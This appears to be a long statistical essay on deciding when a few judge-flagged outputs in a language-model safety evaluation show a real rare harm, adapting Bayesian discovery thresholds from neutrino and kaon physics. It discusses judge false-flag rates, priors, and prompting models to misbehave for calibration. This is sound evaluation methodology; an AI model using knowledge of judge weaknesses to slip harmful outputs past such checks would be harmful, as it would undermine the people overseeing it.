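# Detecting rare dangerous behaviour in model evaluations with Bayesian discovery thresholds

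## Counting rare harmful outputs with an imperfect judge

A Bayesian discovery threshold is a rule, fixed before the data arrive, for deciding when a few counts are enough evidence that a rare process is real. Physicists use such rules when they search for radioactive decays so rare that a large detector may record only a handful in several years, along with a handful of unrelated background counts. In *Signal discovery in sparse spectra*, Caldwell and Kröninger (2006) proposed a Bayesian version in which physicists claim a discovery only if the probability that background alone produced the counts is at most 0.0001.

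Before releasing a language model, developers run it thousands of times to see whether it ever does something dangerous, such as giving usable instructions for making a weapon. Nobody can read all the transcripts, so a second program usually sorts them, and it makes mistakes. If it flags three outputs in ten thousand, the developers have to work out whether the model did something dangerous or the program was wrong all three times.

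### What an evaluation counts

An evaluation for a dangerous behaviour starts with prompts or tasks that give the model a chance to show it. A *rollout* is one run of the model on one prompt or task, and may be a single answer or a long session with tools. A *judge* (a program, another language model or a person) then labels each rollout harmful or harmless. A rollout labelled harmful is a *positive*, even if the judge is wrong. The raw result is the number of positives out of the total number of rollouts.

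*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that automates all of this. Language models write the scenarios and play the user, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, with 7 or more counting as a positive. The published benchmarks use three suites of 100 rollouts for each pairing of model and behaviour. That is plenty to detect a behaviour that occurs in a tenth of rollouts, but one that occurs once in 10,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing at least once in 300.

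Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a narrower set of prompts but sampled many more answers to each. They sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and counted an answer as harmful if the judge scored it at 0.75 or more out of 1. Both designs use a cut-off to turn a graded score into a yes or a no. Moving the cut-off to flag fewer harmless answers means missing more harmful ones, and vice versa.

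Rates as low as 1 in 10,000 matter because models handle far more queries in use than in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for deployed models. ChatGPT alone received over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to a United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If 1 in 10,000 of those messages drew a harmful reply, there would be more than 250,000 harmful replies a day. That rate is realistic, since Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured many kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT traffic at between 1 and 100 per 100,000 replies. According to *PosteriorBench* (2026), behaviour too rare to appear in testing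 can also occur after release because users send more varied inputs than testers do.

Evaluators can also search for prompts that make the model fail. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) object in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that such a search finds where a model fails but doesn't show how probable the failure is under any stated mix of prompts. Counting harmful outputs over a stated mix does give a rate, but N independent rollouts at a harm rate of p contain only N × p harmful ones on average. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, for example, 10,000 rollouts contain one on average.

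### Why rarity defeats a good judge

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The *false-flag rate* is the probability that it flags a harmless rollout, and the *detection rate* is the probability that it flags a truly harmful one. (Statisticians call them the false positive rate and the true positive rate.)

If a model produces a harmful output once in 10,000 rollouts, a judge that catches 80% of harmful rollouts and wrongly flags 2 in 10,000 harmless ones will, on average, be wrong about most of what it flags. A run of 10,000 rollouts contains an average of one harmful rollout, which contributes 0.8 expected flags. The other 9,999 contribute about 2.0. Of the 2.8 expected flags, only 0.8, or about 29%, are correct.

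*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, gives the general formula. In the terms used here:

share of positives that are real = (harm rate × detection rate) / (harm rate × detection rate + (1 − harm rate) × false-flag rate)

With the same judge, the share of positives that are real is 98% at a harm rate of 1 in 100, 80% at 1 in 1,000 and 4% at 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need a false-flag rate below about 1 in 110,000 for nine in ten positives to be real. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% at that harm rate would increase the share only from 29% to 33%. Overlooking the effect of the harm rate is known as the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel.

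Real judges can do far worse than the one in this example. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models check citations. If 2% of entries are bad, only 4.0% of the entries that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 flags are bad, and the rest are false alarms.

An evaluator with only three positives should read them all, but human readers also make errors. In *PreAct-Bench*, the human annotators who rated model behaviour from 0 to 5 reached an average agreement of 0.469, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some behaviour is also hard to recognise from the transcript. Williams and colleagues note that graders looking for deception often depend on the model's written reasoning to judge its intent.

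The false-flag rate is also difficult to measure. Evaluators usually run the judge on a *calibration set* of transcripts whose true labels they already know. Gupta and colleagues used 40 hand-labelled transcripts. Even if all 40 had been harmless, a judge with a false-flag rate of 2 in 100, a hundred times the rate above, would have had a 45% chance of producing no false flags.

### Counts that vary by chance

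The 29% calculation assumes the harm rate is known, but the evaluator is trying to find that rate and has only the count to work from. Counts vary by chance, so a judge with two expected false flags will sometimes produce none and sometimes five.

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count when there are many independent opportunities and each has a small chance of success. If μ is the expected count, then

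P(n | μ) = μⁿ e^(−μ) / n!

For example, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. Here μ is 3, so the probability of seeing nothing is e^(−3), or about 5%.

At a harm rate of one in a million, a million queries a day produce one harmful output a day on average, but the probability of at least one on a given day is only 63%. These two quantities are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues state the average correctly but equate it with the probability in a footnote.

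For a run with 2 expected false flags and a model that never produces anything harmful, the probabilities are as follows.

| Positives | Exactly this many | At least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 59.4% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 32.3% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 0.34% | 0.45% |
| 8 | 0.09% | 0.11% |

Three positives are therefore unremarkable, since a third of such runs would have three or more. The row for one positive is also relevant to experiments like that of Angell and colleagues, who report how many requests drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. A judge that wrongly flagged 2 answers in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 86% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. Nothing suggests that their judge was that bad, but the accuracy of such a count depends on the judge's false-flag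 rate.

The formula assumes that rollouts are independent, but they often are not. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to elicit the behaviour. If an evaluator samples each prompt many times, one bad prompt can produce a dozen positives. The totals are then *overdispersed*, meaning that they vary more from one set of prompts to the next than they would under a Poisson distribution.

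### Bayes' theorem and the Bayes factor

The table gives the probability of the count if the model is harmless. An evaluator wants the reverse, the probability that the model is harmless given the count. Bayes' theorem connects the two. Particle Data Group's *Probability* (2020), part of a standard reference work for physicists, has it in its shortest form:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

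The last term is the *prior*, the degree of belief in the theory before the measurement. In the example above, a rollout picked at random has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 of being harmful. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the degree of belief after the measurement. If the judge flags that rollout, the posterior probability is 29%.

The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. The judge flags a harmful rollout with probability 0.8 and a harmless one with probability 0.0002, so one flag has a Bayes factor of 4,000 in favour of harm. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by this factor gives posterior odds of about 2 to 5, the same 29% probability as before. A factor of 4,000 is strong evidence, but the flagged rollout is still more likely to be harmless because the prior probability of harm is only 1 in 10,000. For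 GPT-5.1 in *HALLMARK*, dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives a Bayes factor of only about 2 per flag.

The same reasoning works for a whole run. Suppose the judge flags seven rollouts. That count has a probability of 0.34% if the expected number is 2 and 14.9% if it is 7, so the Bayes factor is 43 in favour of the higher figure. But the evaluator doesn't know in advance how many harmful outputs to expect if the model produces them, and so has to average the probability of the data over a prior for that number. With a prior spread evenly over 0 to 20 extra positives, the factor drops from 43 to about 15, because much of the prior covers numbers that make a count of seven unlikely.

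Cowan and Lista (2025) warn in *Statistics*, the Particle Data Group's review of the subject, that the Bayes factor depends on the priors for the unknown quantities inside each hypothesis, though not on how plausible the hypotheses themselves seemed at the outset. Those priors must be proper probability distributions that are meaningful over their whole range. Widening the flat prior from 0–20 to 0–200 reduces the factor for the same seven positives to about 1.5, which is hardly any evidence. The range of a flat prior matters a great deal for deciding whether there is a signal, but hardly matters for estimating the signal's size, as long as the range is wide enough. The Particle Data Group concedes that there is no general rule for choosing a prior.

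### The detector and the decays

Caldwell and Kröninger developed their method for GERDA, a planned array of germanium detectors that would look for neutrinoless double beta decay. Physicists expect this nuclear decay only if the neutrino is its own antiparticle. Earlier experiments had found that its half-life, if it happened at all, was longer than about 10²⁵ years. GERDA was to collect an exposure of 100 kilogram-years, for example by watching 20 kilograms of germanium for five years. During that exposure, its designers expected about 10 background counts in the relevant energy range and fewer than 20 real decays, possibly none.

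Rollouts correspond to exposure, false flags to background, and harmful rollouts that the judge catches to decays. Physicists can use the energy of each count to help tell decays from background, because real decays would cluster in a narrow line at a known energy, while the background spreads evenly across the range. A yes-or-no judge gives only the total number of positives.

### Two questions and a running example

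The evaluator has to decide how many positives are enough to stop believing that they are all false flags, given the run's fixed size and the judge's error rates.

The question of how many trials an evaluator needs is ambiguous, because "trial" can mean two things. It can mean a rollout, which requires a call to the model and provides evidence about it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives an example of too few rollouts, in which a run of a million conversations is unlikely to catch a failure that occurs once in ten million. (The Poisson formula puts the chance of at least one occurrence at about 10%.) A trial can also mean a *simulated run*, one computer-generated outcome of the entire evaluation. The computer draws random numbers of true and false positives, applies the decision rule, and repeats. The share of simulated runs that pass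 the rule estimates how sensitive the evaluation would be. Caldwell and Kröninger generated 1,000 simulated runs for each setting they studied. A million would have made that estimate more precise but provided no more evidence about germanium.

In an example that illustrates both questions, an evaluator runs 10,000 rollouts with a judge whose false-flag rate is 2 in 10,000. The *background*, B, is the expected number of false flags in the whole run, here 2. The *signal*, S, is the expected number of positives from truly harmful rollouts. The total number of positives follows a Poisson distribution with mean B + S. Under the *background-only hypothesis*, H, every positive is a false flag, so S is zero. If H is false, S has a uniform prior from 0 to 20.

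At a detection rate of 80%, a signal of 20 corresponds to 25 harmful rollouts, or a harm rate of 1 in 400. A harm rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a signal of 0.8, so we expect 2.8 positives, compared with 2 for a harmless model. The flat prior puts only 4% of its weight on harm rates that low or lower.

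## The probability that every positive is a false flag

In their 2006 paper in *Physical Review D*, Caldwell and Kröninger calculate the probability that background alone produced the counts and compare it with a threshold. They then estimate the signal if the result passes the threshold, or set an upper limit on it if not.

### From counts to a posterior

Either the background-only hypothesis H is true or its negation, not-H, is true and the signal process contributes to the counts. The probabilities of the two therefore add up to one, and Bayes' theorem gives

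P(H | data) = P(data | H) P₀(H) / [P(data | H) P₀(H) + P(data | not-H) P₀(not-H)]

where P₀ stands for a prior probability. For GERDA, Caldwell and Kröninger set both priors to 0.5, because theorists disagreed about whether the neutrino is its own antiparticle and the experimental picture was unclear.

The two probabilities of the data come from the Poisson distribution. Physicists sort their counts into narrow bins of energy. Let sᵢ be the share of signal counts that should fall in bin i, and bᵢ the share of background counts. The expected number of counts in that bin is

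λᵢ = S × sᵢ + B × bᵢ

The observed number, nᵢ, varies around λᵢ according to a Poisson distribution. If the bins vary independently, the probability of the whole spectrum is the product of the probabilities for the bins:

P(data | S, B) = ∏ᵢ λᵢ^(nᵢ) e^(−λᵢ) / nᵢ!

This formula requires values for S and B, which nobody knows exactly. The solution is to average over the priors for them, p₀(S) and p₀(B). Under H the signal is zero, so only the background needs averaging:

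P(data | H) = ∫ P(data | S = 0, B) p₀(B) dB

Under not-H, both do:

P(data | not-H) = ∫∫ P(data | S, B) p₀(S) p₀(B) dS dB

Putting these two averages into Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of H. A discovery requires this probability to be at most 0.0001, and Caldwell and Kröninger propose a weaker threshold of 0.01 for claiming evidence for a signal.

They also insist that physicists choose the criterion before analysing the data. Otherwise, someone who got a result of 0.00014 could decide afterwards that a threshold of 0.0002 was strict enough. In a 2011 talk with colleagues, Caldwell and Kröninger applied the same discipline to the priors. The posterior is meant to be a real degree of belief, so a physicist who still doubts the signal after the result passes the discovery threshold can't have believed the prior.

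### Four assumptions and a footnote

The derivation makes four assumptions:

- The spectrum covers a limited region of interest.
- The shape of a possible signal in that region is known.
- The shape of the background is known.
- The counts in each bin follow a Poisson distribution.

Caldwell and Kröninger note that physicists can relax the two assumptions about shape by adding priors for the shapes. The amount of background can also vary within its prior.

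The method treats the background's shape as known, so it ignores possible background from unknown sources. This caveat, in a second footnote, matters more to an evaluator. Strictly, a low posterior for H means only that the expected background doesn't explain the counts. Calling the remainder a signal also requires assuming that nothing else could have produced it.

Judges can easily have unknown sources of false flags. For example, a new set of prompts might lead the model to write harmless crime fiction that the judge mistakes for real instructions. Suppose an evaluator gives such a surprise a prior probability of 1% and splits the other 99% evenly between H and a real signal. If the surprise could add anything from 0 to 20 false flags, with the same flat prior as the signal, the two would explain any number of positives equally well, and the odds of a surprise to a real signal would stay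 at 1 to 49.5. The probability that every positive is a false flag could then never fall below about 2%, so no count would pass even the evidence threshold.

The count can't rule out such a source, so other information is needed, and the obvious way to get it is to read the positives. Caldwell and Kröninger's 2011 talk gives a procedure for when physicists can't list every possible explanation. They first check whether the data would be surprising under H. If so, they compare all the explanations they have and check that the best one also fits the data well. If it doesn't, they look for another.

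### One count and a known background

With a yes-or-no judge there is only one bin, which contains all n positives, and the assumptions about shape no longer matter. If B is also known exactly, P(n | H) is just the Poisson probability of n with mean B. (In practice B is an estimate, which makes the thresholds harder to reach.)

With a flat prior for S from 0 to a maximum Smax, the other probability is an average of Poisson probabilities over means from B to B + Smax. Let F(n; μ) be the probability of n or fewer counts when the mean is μ. As μ increases, F falls at a rate equal to the Poisson probability of exactly n, so the integral is a difference between two values of F:

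P(n | not-H) = [F(n; B) − F(n; B + Smax)] / Smax

In the running example, B is 2 and Smax is 20. For seven positives, P(n | H) is 0.0034. F(7; 2) is 0.9989 and F(7; 22) is 0.0002, so P(n | not-H) is 0.9987 / 20, or 0.0499. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of H is 0.0034 / (0.0034 + 0.0499), or 6.4%. The same calculation for other counts gives this table.

| Positives | Probability under H | Probability under not-H | Posterior probability of H | Result |
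|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0.7% | 95.2% | |
| 1 | 27.1% | 2.0% | 93.0% | |
| 2 | 27.1% | 3.4% | 88.9% | |
| 3 | 18.0% | 4.3% | 80.8% | |
| 4 | 9.0% | 4.7% | 65.6% | |
| 5 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 42.3% | |
| 6 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 19.5% | |
| 7 | 0.34% | 5.0% | 6.4% | |
| 8 | 0.086% | 5.0% | 1.7% | |
| 9 | 0.019% | 5.0% | 0.38% | Evidence |
| 10 | 0.0038% | 5.0% | 0.077% | Evidence |
| 11 | 0.00069% | 5.0% | 0.014% | Evidence |
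| 12 | 0.00012% | 4.9% | 0.0023% | Discovery |

With three positives, the probability that all three are false flags is therefore 81%. Claiming evidence requires nine positives and claiming a discovery requires twelve, and eleven falls just short of a discovery. Each additional positive multiplies the Bayes factor in favour of a signal by roughly (n + 1) / B, so going from eleven to twelve multiplies it by about six.

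A count can be rare under H and still leave H quite probable. A harmless model would produce six or more positives in only 1.7% of runs, but the posterior probability of H after six positives is 19.5%, because six is not a very likely count under not-H either. *The Bayesian Approach to Discovery* (Berger, 2011) gives a similar case from particle physics, with six counts observed and an expected background of 2.2. Background alone would produce six or more counts with probability 2.5%, but with even prior odds and a different prior for the signal, the posterior probability of background alone is 21%.

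Physicists have used the single-count version themselves. Kröninger, Pandola and Tretyak, in *Feasibility study of the observation of the neutrino accompanied double beta-decay*, applied it to a related germanium decay, with even prior odds, a flat prior up to the existing experimental limit and the same discovery threshold. They compared three rules for selecting candidate decays:

| Selection rule | Real decays kept | Background counts per kilogram-year | Longest half-life with an even chance of discovery |
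|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 28% | 170.2 | 1.3 × 10²³ years |
| Middle | 5.2% | 2.7 | 1.9 × 10²³ years |
| Strict | 0.6% | 0.2 | 0.7 × 10²³ years |

A longer half-life means a rarer decay, so the middle rule was the most sensitive. The strict rule removed nearly all the background but lost too many real decays. An evaluator could make the same mistake by raising the judge's cut-off until the false flags disappear.

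### The estimate or the limit

If the result passes either threshold, the second step is to estimate the signal. Bayes' theorem gives a joint posterior for S and B, and integrating over B leaves a posterior for S alone. Caldwell and Kröninger report the most probable value of S, with an uncertainty interval from the 16th to the 84th percentile of the distribution.

For twelve positives in the running example, the most probable signal is 10 (twelve minus the two expected false flags), and the range is 7.4 to 14.3. At a detection rate of 80%, that corresponds to a harm rate of 1 in 800, and the range is about 1 in 1,080 to 1 in 560.

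If the result passes neither threshold, the evaluator reports an upper limit, usually the value that S lies below with 90% probability. For three positives the limit is 4.9, which means a harm rate below about 1 in 1,600. This limit assumes that not-H is true and the signal is too weak to stand out. If the evaluator took into account the 81% probability that there is no signal, the 90% limit would fall from 4.9 to 1.9. Leaving that probability out is the cautious choice for a safety evaluation because it gives the higher limit.

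### What moves the thresholds

The thresholds of nine and twelve depend on the background, the prior odds and the prior for the size of the signal. The table shows the effect of changing one of these at a time.

| Change to the running example | Positives for evidence | Positives for discovery |
|---|---|---|
| None (B = 2, Smax = 20, even odds) | 9 | 12 |
| B = 0.01 | 2 | 3 |
| Smax = 200 | 10 | 13 |
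| Smax = 8,000 | 12 | 15 |
| Prior probability of a signal 1% | 12 | 14 |

The probability of H depends most on the expected background. An expected background of 0.01 means a false-flag rate of one in a million. Two positives are then evidence and three are a discovery, but after a single positive the probability of H is still about 17%. Exactly one positive has a probability of 1% under H and, with the flat prior, only 5% under not-H, so the Bayes factor against H is only about 5.

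Lowering the prior probability of a signal from 50% to 1% multiplies the prior odds against it by 99. Nine positives meet the evidence threshold with the 50% prior, but with the 1% prior they leave H at 27%. Each further positive multiplies the Bayes factor by at least five at these counts, so three more are enough to reach the evidence threshold, and another two after that are enough to reach discovery.

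A prior of 1% has a precedent in physics. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) describes a 1980s search for a forbidden decay of the kaon, an unstable particle. Cousins personally put the probability of the new force that the decay would have revealed at about 1%. Earlier experiments had ruled out decay rates above about 1 in 10⁸, which he took as roughly the top of the plausible range. An evaluator could set Smax, the maximum signal, in the same way. If earlier tests had excluded harm rates above 1 in 400, an Smax of 20 would be reasonable for this run.

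### Why a wide prior counts against a signal

Raising Smax from 20 to 200 lowers the probability of each count between about 5 and 12 under not-H from 5% to 0.5%, while P(n | H) stays the same. The Bayes factor in favour of a signal is therefore ten times smaller, as with the seven positives earlier.

Cousins derives the same result for measurements with normally distributed errors. When the prior for the signal is much wider than the measurement error, the Bayes factor in favour of no signal increases in proportion to the prior's width. Dennis Lindley left out this width in his 1957 paper on the conflict between Bayesian and conventional tests, and Maurice Bartlett corrected him the same year. Physicists and statisticians often call this penalty for a wide prior an Ockham factor, after Ockham's razor, because a hypothesis that allows almost any result gains less support from the one observed.

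The penalty is reasonable if the prior reflects what the evaluator believes, but not if the evaluator chose a huge range just to seem open-minded. Berger calls such vague priors "horrible" for testing hypotheses. He recommends repeating the calculation over every plausible width and hoping that the conclusion holds. It mostly does in the running example. In the extreme case, Smax is 8,000, which at a detection rate of 80% would mean that all 10,000 rollouts were harmful. This range is 400 times as wide as the original but adds only three positives to each threshold.

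A range can also be too narrow. With Smax at 2, which allows harm rates only up to 1 in 4,000, an evaluator would need twelve positives for evidence instead of nine. Nine would be surprising under H, but also under a signal that adds at most two to the expected count.

The prior for S can make a discovery easier only up to a point. The most favourable prior puts all its weight on the value of S that fits the data best, which an evaluator could know only after seeing the count. With two expected false flags and nine positives, that value is 7. Berger uses this prior to calculate the lowest probability that any prior for S could give to H. With the same expected false flags and even prior odds, this prior would require eight positives for the evidence threshold and eleven for discovery, one fewer in each case than the flat prior.

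### Priors of different shapes

Caldwell and Kröninger tested how much the shape of the prior for S affected their results. Besides the flat prior, they tried a pessimistic one that favours small signals by falling off as e^(−S/10), and a peaking one built around the number of decays implied by an earlier claim of detection. The pessimistic prior raised the lower limit that GERDA could set on the half-life by about 10%. The peaking prior lowered it by 50%, so the experiment could exclude only signals twice as large as before. They concluded that substantial data are needed to change a strongly held opinion, and that scientists should aim for consensus priors. In the 2011 talk, they suggested that a committee of particle physicists should set these, possibly with an optimistic and a pessimistic prior for each process.

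Their test covered limits but not discovery thresholds. In the running example, the pessimistic prior lowers the limit for three positives from 4.9 to 4.4, a change similar in size to theirs, but the thresholds stay at nine positives for evidence and twelve for discovery. Berger's recommended prior, B / (S + B)², gives the same thresholds. It sets no maximum signal size and puts half its weight on signals smaller than the background. The thresholds are therefore fairly stable for reasonable priors, while the limit varies more because it depends directly on how the prior treats small signals.

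None of these priors was designed for harm rates that could range from one in a million to one in a few hundred. Cousins notes that many experimenters think about such ranges in orders of magnitude. This would suggest a prior that gives equal weight to each factor of ten, though he doubts that it describes what they really believe. If an evaluator used such a prior for harm rates from 1 in a million to 1 in 400, 59% of its weight would be on rates below 1 in 10,000, compared with 4% for the flat prior. An evaluator can hardly distinguish rates that low from zero with 10,000 rollouts, so a low count would move the posterior much less in either direction than it would under the flat prior.

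### What the energy spectrum adds

So far the running example has used only the number of positives, but GERDA's physicists could also use the energy of each count. They expected about one background count per 10 keV across a region 100 keV wide. Real decays would form a line at 2,039 keV with a standard deviation of only about 2.1 keV, set by the detectors' resolution.

Selecting counts by energy therefore removes most of the background. About 95% of real decays would fall within a window 8.4 keV wide, where physicists would expect fewer than one background count. With a known background and a flat prior up to about 82 decays (the maximum that Caldwell and Kröninger used), physicists would need 29 counts for a discovery if they used the whole 100 keV region, but only nine if they used just the window.

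The full calculation with 1 keV bins also uses where each count falls, because a count at the centre of the line is stronger evidence than one at its edge. Counts far from the line help to estimate the background. In one of the paper's simulated spectra, which contained 20 real decays and 8 background counts, the most probable signal was 19.8. Subtracting the expected background of 10 from the total would have given 18.

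### A judge's score in place of energy

Caldwell and Kröninger point out that data can be binned by any quantity, not just energy. Many judges already produce a suitable quantity, such as the 1-to-10 score that Gupta and colleagues reduced to yes or no. If harmful rollouts tend to get 9 or 10 while false flags mostly get 7 or 8, keeping the score would help separate them.

Berger gives a formula that shows how much. For a known background, the Bayes factor in favour of a signal is

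∫ e^(−S) ∏ⱼ [1 + (S / B) × r(xⱼ)] p₀(S) dS

The product runs over the positives, and xⱼ is the score of positive j. The ratio r(x) is the share of truly harmful positives that get score x, divided by the share of false flags that do. If r is 1 for every score, the formula reduces to the one for the total count.

Suppose that 80% of truly harmful positives score 9 or 10 but only 10% of false flags do. Then r is 8 for a high score and about 0.22 for a low one. Without the scores, five positives leave H at 42% in the running example. With them, the result depends on which five they are:

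| Scores of the five positives | Posterior probability of H |
|---|---|
| All 7 or 8 | 91% |
| Two at 7 or 8, three at 9 or 10 | 1.9% |
| All 9 or 10 | 0.013% |

Five high scores would come very close to a discovery, which otherwise takes twelve positives. But this result depends on the assumed shares. If 20% rather than 10% of false flags scored 9 or 10, the posterior for five high scores would be 0.31%, about 25 times higher. If only 40% rather than 80% of harmful positives scored that high, the effect would be the same, because only the ratio of the two shares matters. And if the evaluator had no idea which of ten scores the harmful rollouts would get, Berger's formula would give the evidence from each score only a tenth of its weight.

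Particle physicists already use scores in this way. The LHCb experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider looks for B⁰ mesons decaying into two muons, which should happen about once in 10¹⁰ decays. In *Evidence for the decay B⁰ → μ⁺μ⁻ and improved measurements* (2026), the LHCb collaboration sorted candidate decays into five bins by their score from a machine-learning classifier and fitted the energy-like spectrum in all five bins together. The fit used maximum likelihood rather than Bayesian averaging. The physicists trained the classifier on simulated decays and corrected the simulated distribution of scores using real examples of a far more common decay of the same meson, into a kaon and a pion. They didn't look at the part of the spectrum where the signal would appear until they had settled all their methods.

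In place of that common decay, an evaluator needs transcripts that are known to be harmful and that resemble the rare ones. One way to get them is to instruct a model to misbehave. Gupta and colleagues gave models system prompts that produced ten unusual behaviours and ran 50 rollouts for each. For nine of the ten, their tool scored the prompted models clearly higher than the unprompted ones. For the tenth, self-promotion, the unprompted model promoted itself just as often. But a model told to misbehave may do so more openly than one that does it spontaneously. If so, the evaluator would expect spontaneous harmful rollouts to score higher than they do, and might dismiss a real one that scored 7.

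Judges also differ in how consistently they score, much as detectors differ in energy resolution. Gupta and colleagues had several models score the same 50 transcripts five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a lot, especially for transcripts with higher average scores. That variation would blur the high end of the distribution, where the harmful rollouts should be.

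An evaluator can learn the score distributions from labelled data instead of assuming them. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, do this with a model much like Caldwell and Kröninger's. They sort a classifier's scores into bins and jointly estimate the distribution for true cases, the distribution for the rest, and the share of true cases in a new unlabelled sample. Uncertainty about the distributions then carries over into uncertainty about that share. Their method doesn't give separate weight to the possibility that there are no true cases at all, so an evaluator would still need the hypothesis H. Their tests on product and film reviews also used 250 labelled examples, half of them true cases, and few evaluators have 125 genuine examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts.

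Their key assumption is that true cases have the same distribution of scores in the labelled data as in the new sample, and that the same holds for non-cases. This can fail when the labelled transcripts come from a different model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that reusing a judge's calibration across models can seriously distort estimates even when the judge's accuracy differs only moderately between them. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrated a judge's scores on one model's answers and tested the calibration on four other versions. It held for three but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, giving that version's answers scores that were too high. This is worrying for a safety evaluation because the calibration failed on the one model that was behaving badly.

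Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling a small random sample from each new model to check that the calibration still holds. For rare harms, this checks how the judge scores the new model's harmless rollouts, but almost never how it scores the harmful ones. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 250 rollouts has a 2.5% chance of containing a harmful example. An evaluator who has no trustworthy source for the distribution of scores on harmful rollouts is better off using the total count, with its thresholds of nine and twelve.

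## When the false-flag rate is only an estimate

The thresholds of nine and twelve positives assume that the evaluator knows the expected number of false flags exactly. In practice, the evaluator estimates that number from a calibration set of harmless transcripts. If the estimate is too low, ordinary false flags will look like a signal.

Suppose that in the running example the judge flagged 4 of 20,000 harmless transcripts. The best estimate of B for 10,000 rollouts is still 2, but evidence now requires eleven positives and a discovery requires seventeen.

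### Counts on and off the source

Gamma-ray astronomers have the same difficulty. A telescope pointed at a possible source collects gamma rays from the background as well as from any source that is there, so astronomers also observe a patch of sky with no source to estimate the background. They call this the *On/Off problem*. Its inputs are the count on the source, the count off the source, and the ratio of the two exposures. Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker point out in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance* that particle physicists do the same when they count events in a "sideband", a range of measurements close to the one where the signal might be.

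| Astronomy | Evaluation | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| On count, n | Positives in the evaluation | 11, say |
| Off count, k | False flags in the calibration set | 4 |
| Off exposure divided by on exposure, τ | Harmless transcripts per rollout | 2 |

The comparison works only if the off region contains no signal. Knoetig (2014), in *Signal discovery, limits, and uncertainties with sparse On/Off measurements*, warns that signal counts sometimes leak into it. In an evaluation, this would happen if the calibration set contained harmful transcripts that the judge rightly flagged. These would inflate B and help hide a real signal. The background must also be the same in both regions. Vianello (2018), in *Significance of an Excess in a Counting Experiment*, treats any difference in background as a separate error that collecting more off counts does not remove.

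### From four false flags to new thresholds

The number of false flags in the calibration set follows a Poisson distribution with mean τB, here 2B, so the probability of four false flags is proportional to B⁴e^(−2B). Multiplying by a prior of 1/B, which gives equal weight to every factor of ten, leaves B³e^(−2B). This is a Gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 2, which has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. In general, with k false flags, the shape is k and the rate is τ.

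Under H, the evaluator has to average the Poisson probability of n positives over this distribution. Casadei (2014), in *Objective Bayesian analysis of "on/off" measurements*, gives the general result, which here becomes

P(n | H) = [(n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!)] × [τ / (1 + τ)]^k × [1 / (1 + τ)]^n

Under not-H, the evaluator also averages over S, using the same flat prior from 0 to 20. The resulting probability of the observed count stays close to 5% for counts from about 5 to 14, so almost all the change comes from H.

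| Positives | Probability of H if B is exactly 2 | Probability of H if B comes from 4 flags in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.8% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 17.9% |
| 9 | 0.38% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 0.077% | 1.9% |
| 11 | 0.014% | 0.81% |
| 12 | 0.0023% | 0.34% |
| 16 | below 0.001% | 0.0101% |
| 17 | below 0.001% | 0.0042% |

Sixteen positives fall just short of the discovery threshold. An evaluator who ignored the uncertainty in the false-flag rate and announced a discovery at twelve would understate the probability of H by a factor of about 150.

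The probability of exactly eleven positives under H is 58 times higher than it was with a known background, because the calculation now allows for a false-flag rate higher than the estimate. If all eleven are false flags, the judge has wrongly flagged 15 of 30,000 transcripts, which suggests a B of about 5. The four flags in the calibration set don't rule that out, since they leave a 4% probability that B is above 4.

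Each extra positive also adds less evidence when the background is estimated. With a known background, the twelfth positive multiplied the Bayes factor by about six. With an estimated one, each extra positive divides P(n | H) by (1 + τ)(n + 1)/(n + k), which is 2.4 at n = 11 and never exceeds 1 + τ, or 3. This is why the discovery threshold rises by five positives and the evidence threshold by only two.

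For the same reason, the prior for S matters more when B is estimated. Raising its maximum from 20 to 200 added one positive to each threshold when B was known, but here it raises the first threshold from 11 to 14 and the second from 17 to 19.

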